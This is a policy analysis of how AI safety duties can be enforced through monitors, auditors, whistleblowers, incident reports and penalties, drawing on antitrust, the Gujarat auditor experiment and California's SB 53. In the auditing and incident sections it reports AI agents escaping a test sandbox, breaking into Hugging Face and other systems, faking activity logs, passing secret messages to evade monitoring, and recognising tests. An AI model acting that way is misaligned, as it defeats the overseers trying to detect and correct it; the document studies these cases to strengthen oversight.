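The list of actions to block has the weakness McBarnet found in precise rules. A model could avoid all four actions and still undermine its developer's control, for example by writing a subtle flaw into security software. The duty could instead require the developer to block all attempts to undermine control, "including" the four listed actions. That would cover the flawed software, but honest developers would be less certain what they had to build.

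The quality of the blocking system is even harder to specify. Two systems could both match the description even if one stops 95% of simulated attacks and the other stops 20%. A minimum success rate would exclude the worse system, but a developer could meet it by choosing easy attacks, so someone else would have to choose them.

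## Outside monitors and auditors

A minimum success rate for a blocking system means little if the developer chooses the simulated attacks used to test it, and test records are useless unless somebody reads them. An outsider with access to the company needs to choose the attacks and read the records. In antitrust cases, this outsider is usually a monitor who oversees compliance with a single order. AI policy relies more on auditors, who check a company's practices or claims against a stated standard and report a conclusion. Monitors and auditors may fail because they see too little, lack the expertise to understand what they see, depend on the company for income, or have no power to act on problems.

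### Three monitors for Microsoft and Google

The 2002 decree against Microsoft created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, but the decree excluded anyone who had recently worked for the company or a competitor. Members also could not work for either for two years afterwards. They could read Microsoft's source code, inspect its documents and interview its staff, provided they kept what they learned confidential.

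Much of the committee's work concerned the communications protocols that Microsoft had to open to other firms. The committee's engineers tested the technical documents and kept finding errors, which was one reason the court extended parts of the decree from 2007 to 2011. Lawyers would have struggled to find those errors. But the committee could not order Microsoft to do anything, the government could not use its findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. These limits may have made Microsoft's engineers more candid, but the government would have had to gather the evidence again to prove a breach.

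The European Commission gave its own Microsoft monitor more power. After its 2004 decision, it made Microsoft pay for a monitoring trustee who could demand documents, visit premises, question staff and examine source code. The Commission chose Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from a list that Microsoft had proposed. Barrett still judged Microsoft's technical documents inadequate, and the Commission relied on his findings when it fined the company €280.5 million in 2006.

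In 2007 the EU's General Court struck down part of the trustee's mandate, ruling that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers to the trustee or make Microsoft pay the trustee's costs. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission has not since appointed a trustee in an Article 7 case, where a firm has broken the law and the Commission imposes the terms. Under Article 9, where firms offer their own commitments, it has appointed trustees in about half of the purely behavioral cases and all of the structural ones. An AI law could avoid leaving imposed terms without an outside monitor by stating expressly what the monitor may inspect and who pays.

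The newest of the three monitors oversees Google. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The order created a technical committee, whose members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence and data security. Hammer recounts in *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* that Mehta borrowed a phrase from the Microsoft litigation and called the committee the "enforcement arm of the government". Mehta largely accepted the government's terms for it, but gave Google an express right to object to any of the committee's decisions.

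Mehta worried about "being called in as a referee to the minutiae" of the judgment, a fair concern for a court with other cases. Google's right to object makes such disputes more likely, but it also protects the company from the expert committee's mistakes. Mehta also rejected the government's sweeping anti-circumvention clause. If Google evaded the order in a way its terms did not cover, the committee could understand what the company was doing and still have no breach to report.

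### Microsoft's missing browser screen

A monitor costs money and annoys the firm, so an authority may let the firm report on itself. The European Commission did this in December 2009, when it accepted Microsoft's commitment to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers. The commitment ran until 2014 without a monitoring trustee, and Microsoft sent the Commission regular reports on its own compliance.

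In May 2011 the browser choice screen stopped appearing on many computers with an updated version of Windows 7. Microsoft's compliance report that December did not mention the problem. The screen was missing until July 2012, after the European Commission had received outside reports and asked Microsoft about the problem, and about 15 million users did not see it. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking a commitment under Article 9.

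Microsoft apologised and blamed a technical error. It said that when it filed the December report, it believed the screen was reaching everyone who should see it. The Commission did not show that Microsoft had removed the screen deliberately, so the breach was not proven to be in bad faith. If Microsoft's account is right, a company can send a regulator a false report without anyone lying, because the people who write it rely on the same faulty system as everyone else.

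A monitor could have found the fault by installing the update on an ordinary European computer and looking at the screen. Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, acknowledged in 2013 that the Commission had been naive to rely on Microsoft to monitor itself. Most AI safety duties are harder to check. An outsider cannot see which safeguards a developer applies to models that only its own staff use, so a mistaken report about them could go unchallenged for much longer.

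### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Replacing a firm's own reports with an auditor's helps only if the auditor tells the truth. The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

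Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed about half the plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed three things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not look for a lenient one.
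- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading might be caught.

In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they had worked backwards from a passing result. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from using more honest auditors.

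Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement compared with how much plants typically differ from one another. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, made most of the reductions. This suggests that honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator with the power to punish plants was reading them.

The auditors' choice can be written in the same form as the firm's decision to evade a duty. Let *B* be what an auditor gains from a false favorable report, mainly future business, *q* the chance that a repeat check exposes it, and *L* the resulting loss. A false report pays when

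*B* > *q* × *L*

Random assignment and central payment reduce *B*, because the plant can no longer reward the auditor. Repeat checks increase *q*. With both changes, honest reporting can be in the auditor's interest even if the penalty *L* is fairly small. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed or whether any one would have worked alone.

The results may not fully carry over to AI. Two competent auditors measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but they may disagree about how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon. A repeat check could still show whether the first team ran the tests it reported and whether it left out any results. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to divide among its auditors, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and few outsiders qualified to assess them. With so few auditors, a public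 body would probably have to choose each developer's auditor from an approved list and replace that auditor every few years.

### Volkswagen and predictable tests

An honest auditor can still get the wrong answer if the test is predictable. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel use and changes in speed. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

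The laboratories measured exhaust emissions accurately. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

An AI developer that knows the test questions could train a model to answer them well without making it safer in general. This may happen even if the developer doesn't intend it, because models can sometimes recognise a test on their own. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. An auditor therefore needs some tests that the developer has not seen and some evidence from ordinary use, such as a random sample of what the developer's AI agents did for its own engineers in a given week.

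### Grades of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for auditing frontier developers. It argues that publishing more information will not be enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outside auditors would see those details and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and models used only internally, since a model can cause harm without being released.

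The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. A reader who sees only that a company "passed an audit" cannot tell a week spent with its public product from months inside its offices. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | How far the auditor can go | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mostly assesses particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
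| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and assesses the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits of early 2026 therefore depended heavily on the audited company's honesty. An auditor at AAL-1 could catch a careless company, or one whose documents contradicted each other. It would be much less likely to catch managers determined to hide something, who are the people a rule against bad-faith compliance is meant to stop.

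The proposal covers auditors' pay less fully than their access. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between auditing and the industry. It says that ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies' money "should also be urgently explored". The Gujarat experiment suggests starting with a common fund and an outside body that appoints the auditors.

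Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. An equivalent for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues add that audit conclusions should lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, because an update to a model can make a report misleading within days.

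Several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so their employers could gain business if governments required audits. The group is otherwise fairly broad and includes Dean Ball, who has defended letting developers set many of their own safety practices. However, the paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Later in 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, unusually deep access to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR interviewed staff and received internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

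*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no fees for its assessments and is funded by donations. AI companies give it access to their models and free use of computing resources. METR therefore still depends on the companies' cooperation, which a company could withdraw if it disliked METR's findings.

This had not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, whose sample size and questions made it weak evidence about risk. To its credit, Anthropic still let METR in again three months later. The May review is better evidence of METR's independence than the headline finding in November,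 because a company about to sell shares to the public may have welcomed news of fast progress.

METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report, which ordinary readers could not see. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

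Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out the company's doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that they might have crossed it.

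The terms of access gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

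Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors, and spreading it could make AI development faster and riskier. But the redactions matter more than usual here, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement without that evidence. Anthropic also decided what to redact, and no independent person ruled on whether each redaction was necessary.

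METR also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The four competitors were willing to show one outsider some of their most sensitive work, but each did so voluntarily and could refuse next time.

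### The White House Accord's auditors

The six signatories of the White House Accord all committed to outside assessment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and ensures the company fixes the problems.

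This structure is sensible, and its best feature is the direct line to the board, because managers cannot easily bury a report that the directors have already received. But the Accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could hire a team like METR for three months and another could hire a consultancy for a week, and both would have kept the same promise. The Accord also does not prohibit a firm from auditing controls it helped design. Desai runs a business that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

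The dates that the White House announced on 3 December leave the same gap. According to Stan, the companies must hire their auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year, but their minimum standards for those controls are not due until a month later. An auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standards to audit against, and the companies will write the standards that follow. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor is to assess whether controls work, but the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post says that the auditor will "monitor model safety". Checking a control once and watching a model continuously are different jobs, and a company could choose the cheaper one.

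As of early December 2026, the Accord had not produced an official list of qualified AI auditors. Accountants are starting to take on the work. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has teamed up with a company called AIUC to combine an established examination of companies' data controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Accountants know how to follow evidence through an organisation and resist pressure from a client, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. METR's researchers have roughly the opposite strengths. A serious audit probably needs both kinds of people. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest that auditors work in consortia.

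*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That body regulates American stockbrokers, who fund it, but a government agency oversees it and must approve its rules. Without similar oversight, the AI companies would collectively choose and pay their own examiner, though sharing one would at least prevent each company from choosing its own.

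State law does not yet fill the gap. More than a year after legislators dropped yearly audits from SB 53, Ziosi and others write that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*), which is a reason to fund better methods and to give each audit finding an expiry date.

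### Could an audit leak secrets?

Companies object that every outsider with access is another person who could leak a secret. The danger is greater in AI than in most industries, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, and a list of weaknesses would help anyone trying to get around the company's safeguards. An auditor's staff may also later work for a competitor.

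These are good reasons to control how auditors see sensitive material, and other industries have had to solve similar problems. Microsoft's technical committee read the company's source code for years. Companies also open their files to financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, though the auditor would need a way to check that the summaries were complete.

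The harder question is what the auditor may publish. In a review of a pilot risk report from 2025, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on Anthropic's redactions, so readers could learn whether an outsider thought they were reasonable. A stronger arrangement would send the full report to a public official with security clearance, who could overrule a redaction that protected the company from embarrassment instead of protecting a secret. The auditor could then publish less while the evidence remained under some public oversight. Governments leak too, so the official should receive the findings and supporting evidence but does not need the model's weights.

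### Auditing against a weak standard

An auditor may correctly confirm that a company has met a standard that requires almost nothing. Gallagher predicts this for Anthropic's compliance framework under SB 53. The auditor's approval could even make things worse by discouraging further scrutiny. American judges came to accept employers' anti-discrimination policies without examining whether they worked, and a judge or official might defer more readily still to an outside expert's approval.

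Better standards are the main answer, and there is a strong case for having someone other than the developer write them. Until they exist, an auditor can help by giving separate opinions on whether the company followed its standard and whether that standard is good enough for the risk. The study of EU antitrust remedies also rated implementation and effectiveness separately. METR's May review came close to the second kind of opinion, because METR assessed whether Anthropic's evidence justified its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would likewise have auditors compare a company with the best practice in the industry and choose their own measures.

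Companies can fairly object that this gives private auditors a power that belongs to legislators. If the second opinion were binding, an auditor who disliked a developer's policy could in effect ban its model. The opinion should therefore be advisory, and public wherever possible. A weak standard would still pass, but the auditor would note its weakness on the certificate.

### Conditions for a credible audit

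The evidence from antitrust, Gujarat and METR points to several conditions. METR's assessment of Anthropic met some of them, but the Accord leaves most to each company.

| Condition | METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the auditor | No; Anthropic invited METR | No; each company hires its own |
| The auditor's income does not depend on the result | Largely; METR takes no fees but needs access and computing from companies | Not addressed |
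| The auditor can see internal records and question staff | Yes, for about 11 weeks | Not addressed |
| A second team can check the auditor's work | Not from the published version, which omits most of the key evidence | Not addressed |
| The auditor can publish its conclusions and say what it could not disclose | Yes | Not addressed |
| Someone has a duty to act on the findings | METR itself could not require any change | The board committee |

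The auditor should also be able to run tests without warning, use tests the developer has not seen, and withdraw a conclusion when the model changes. Its report should state how much the auditor had to take on trust, and the assurance levels would make this easier to compare between companies.

The first condition would probably improve the Accord most for the least money. A company already has to hire an auditor, so letting someone else choose it adds little to the cost. Anthropic has gone partway by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports. The other signatories could let their independent board committees appoint the auditor, though directors also answer to shareholders. A public body would be more independent, but it would need staff expert enough to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

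Giving auditors deep access costs more, but it should not be delayed until the system for appointing them is perfect. If there are too few qualified auditors to examine every model thoroughly, they should focus on the most capable models, including those that a company uses only internally. The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could punish them. The Accord gives the regulator's role to a committee of the company's own board and does not specify what happens if the committee reads a bad report and decides to release the model anyway.

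## Employees, incident reports and outside complaints

An authority enforcing an antitrust order usually has help discovering evasion. Epic asked a judge to enforce the injunction against Apple because Apple's terms cost it money, and SeatGeek could testify about venues' fear of retaliation because it was trying to win their business. When a developer skips a safety test, there is usually no comparable victim to complain. The developer's customers get the model sooner and cannot tell what is missing, and the people a failure would hurt don't yet know it would hurt them. If the model turns out to be harmless, nobody ever has a reason to complain. Without complaints, the chance of a sanction starts close to zero, so a larger fine does little to deter developers from skipping tests.

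Rival developers have a reason to report poor safety work, because a company that delays a model for testing loses sales to one that doesn't. They also have the expertise to recognise it. But they can examine only what a competitor has released, and they may not want to invite a strict reading of rules they also have to follow. The remaining sources are employees, the developers' own incident reports, and outsiders such as watchdog groups, users and companies whose systems a model has damaged.

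### Whom California protects

State officials will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers comply with SB 53, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The act's own protection, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not use a contract to stop such an employee from disclosing a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

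The disclosure must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief officers and directors quarterly, excluding any whom the report accuses. If a covered employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

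Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, including a violation of SB 53.

| Who makes the report | The developer broke SB 53 | The developer created a serious danger but broke no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic |
| Other employee | Protected under the general law | No specific protection |
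| Independent contractor | Generally unprotected | Generally unprotected |

The right-hand column matters most when a company complies in form only. An ordinary engineer can report it as a violation if the company skips a test its framework requires, but not if the company runs a feeble test that the framework allows.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected every employee, along with contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.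 The governor's panel of experts had recommended protecting contractors, and the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect them.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that wider protection would have let more people misuse it, and that companies worried about their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but the act already limits the risk by protecting only disclosures to officials and to people inside the company. A contractor who reports a faked test to the attorney general is not revealing trade secrets to a competitor.

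SB 53 lets a covered employee report a violation before anyone is injured. The Public Press also argues that, short of a predicted catastrophe, the act protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but this misreads the act. Most of the critical safety incidents it lists do require actual harm, but that list only determines which jobs are covered and doesn't limit what employees in those jobs may report.

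Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that companies will litigate every part of the act's definition of a catastrophe. Where no law has been broken, an employee is protected only with grounds to fear a catastrophe that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The act also does not spell out back pay or damages, which are usual in whistleblower law. Developers can also limit who counts as a covered employee, because they write the job descriptions. An engineer who maintains the testing software may see every abandoned test but not be covered, because the job does not make them "responsible" for the risk.

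### Federal bills and payments to informants

A federal bill would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Luskin writes that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, require only that they report in good faith, and set no minimum level of harm. It would also override agreements that force employees into private arbitration. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups have endorsed the bill, and says that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from speaking to the government. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

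Protection from dismissal may not be enough to encourage employees to report problems if they own shares in the company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI released former employees from those terms that year. Even without such an agreement, employees' shares may lose value if their reports delay a major model.

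American law pays informants in some other fields. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues over fraud against the government can generally keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tested whether such payments matter in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and informants can therefore often claim a reward, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, but it may not be due to rewards alone, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

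Copying this system into SB 53 would achieve little at present. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, so a 30% award could not exceed $300,000 per violation, which may be much less than a senior researcher's equity is worth. A fixed payment from a public fund would make the reward independent of the fine. Paying only when the state proves a violation would discourage frivolous claims, but it would offer nothing to someone who reports a danger that the law permits.

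### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must also report on themselves. SB 53 gives them 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
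- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The first three categories require actual harm, partly because of the same late amendments. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report it under the first category unless somebody was hurt.

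In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was killed or injured, and nothing suggests that the incident caused close to $1 billion in damage, so it clearly fell outside the first three categories.

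The fourth is less clear. The act's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and the one OpenAI was running measured hacking ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The article nonetheless reports that the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

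The state's better argument is that the incident did not show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe as the act defines it. That judgement is defensible, but the act did not require it. The office later told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Few people would want it to, but it is not routine for an AI system to break into another company without human direction.

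OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and said it had contacted law enforcement. At the August hearing, its witness would not say whether the incident legally counted as a loss of control, because the investigation was ongoing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

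### Incidents that nobody looks for

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, detected it, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. But Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents were responsible, whereas Epic always knew whose terms it was complaining about.

Anthropic's experience is more worrying because it did not know about its incidents until it searched for them, though it deserves credit for searching. Its witness told the hearing that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and it notified the organisations.

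SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Reviewing logs can therefore create legal duties that a developer might never face if it didn't look. One of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and the act encourages but does not require reports about such models.

A better trigger would depend on what the model did. The law could require developers to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, disables monitoring or alters its own logs, whether or not anyone is hurt. Staff can check those facts without predicting casualties. The office would receive more reports, many of them minor, so it could accept a short notice first and ask for details only when a case seems serious. Ziosi and others also note that California still has to decide how to triage incident reports.

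### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The request came about ten days before the legislative session was due to end, which left little time to act on it in 2026.

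The monitoring duty is the most valuable part, because a developer could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. However, the definition of a serious incident is narrow. It closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but may miss future incidents of a different kind. It probably doesn't cover another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, because posting there need not expose anyone's confidential information.

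Some observers suspect a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, head of an AI control systems company, as saying the added costs could become a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made a similar point in its 2025 letter to the governor, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

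The suspicion is reasonable, but few start-ups train models large enough for SB 53 to apply, and fewer still have enough revenue to face its heaviest duties. The objection would be much stronger if legislators extended the monitoring duty to smaller developers. Kimura also accepts that the safeguards may be necessary whatever OpenAI's motive. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that in September OpenAI then supported state bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors.

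### Watchdogs, users and invited investigators

Watchdog groups work mainly from what companies publish. The Midas Project identified the grounds for its complaints against OpenAI by comparing the company's frameworks with its system cards, which takes patience and expertise but no inside access. This method catches missing documents, broken numerical limits and unannounced amendments. It can also penalise candour, because a company that discloses more gives its critics more to work with, as OpenAI did when it explained its reading of the cybersecurity clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

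Users can test a released model. A user who gets dangerous instructions from it has shown that a safeguard failed, but not that the developer broke its framework. Users cannot test a model that only the developer's staff can access, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face incident.

People outside the companies have no strong official channel. Under SB 53, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review only developers' reports and "may" review the rest. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the yearly summaries that the office will publish from January 2027 will not name companies. A watchdog will therefore be unable to check whether a developer reported a particular incident. Some secrecy is necessary, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit.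 The office could still acknowledge each outside complaint and state within a fixed period whether it had asked the developer about it.

Outsiders whom a company invites in see more, but the company can limit what they examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined agent activity at OpenAI from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded, Mission Local reports. Their findings about the agents were valuable, but they could not establish what managers knew or when. The attorney general, who has announced an investigation into the break-in, can demand records of that.

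### Who can detect what

| Evasion or failure | Who is most likely to notice | What they probably cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The developer weakens its published framework | Watchdog groups | Whether its internal practice changed |
| A release breaks a published limit or omits a promised document | Watchdog groups and users | Whether the developer did the work privately |
| Staff skip a test or run it badly | Employees and contractors who work on testing | Whether managers ordered it |
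| Managers choose a narrow reading to avoid a bad result | Employees present when they decide | The full record, without a subpoena |
| A model breaks into another organisation | The victim | Which developer was responsible |
| A model evades controls inside the developer's own network | The developer, if it monitors the model | How often the same thing happens elsewhere |

A watchdog's complaint is most useful when it raises a specific question that an employee or the attorney general can answer. For example, a watchdog may compare documents and find that an assessment is missing. An employee may know that nobody carried it out, and the attorney general can subpoena the messages that show why.

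A badly run internal test is the hardest case because only a few people may know about it, and some of them may be contractors. If the framework never specified how to run the test, they may have no violation to report. Extending whistleblower protection to everyone who works on a model, and to reports of any serious danger they reasonably believe exists, would do more to expose this kind of evasion than requiring another public document.

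## Penalties and the speed of enforcement

An employee's report may lead the state to act against a developer that skipped a safety test. The developer can still benefit from skipping the test if the penalty is smaller than its profit from releasing the model early, or if the penalty comes after the developer has moved on to the next model.

### What the laws allow

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no penalty for them.

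New York's law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Latham & Watkins reports the same caps for a similar act that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly outside audits, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill makes skipping an audit a violation.

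Legislators in California and New York first proposed much larger penalties. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its two penalty amounts from $10 million and $30 million.

In the EU, the European Commission can impose fines itself, though companies can challenge them in court. For general-purpose models, *Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing to let it evaluate a model, which SB 53's penalty clause does not cover.

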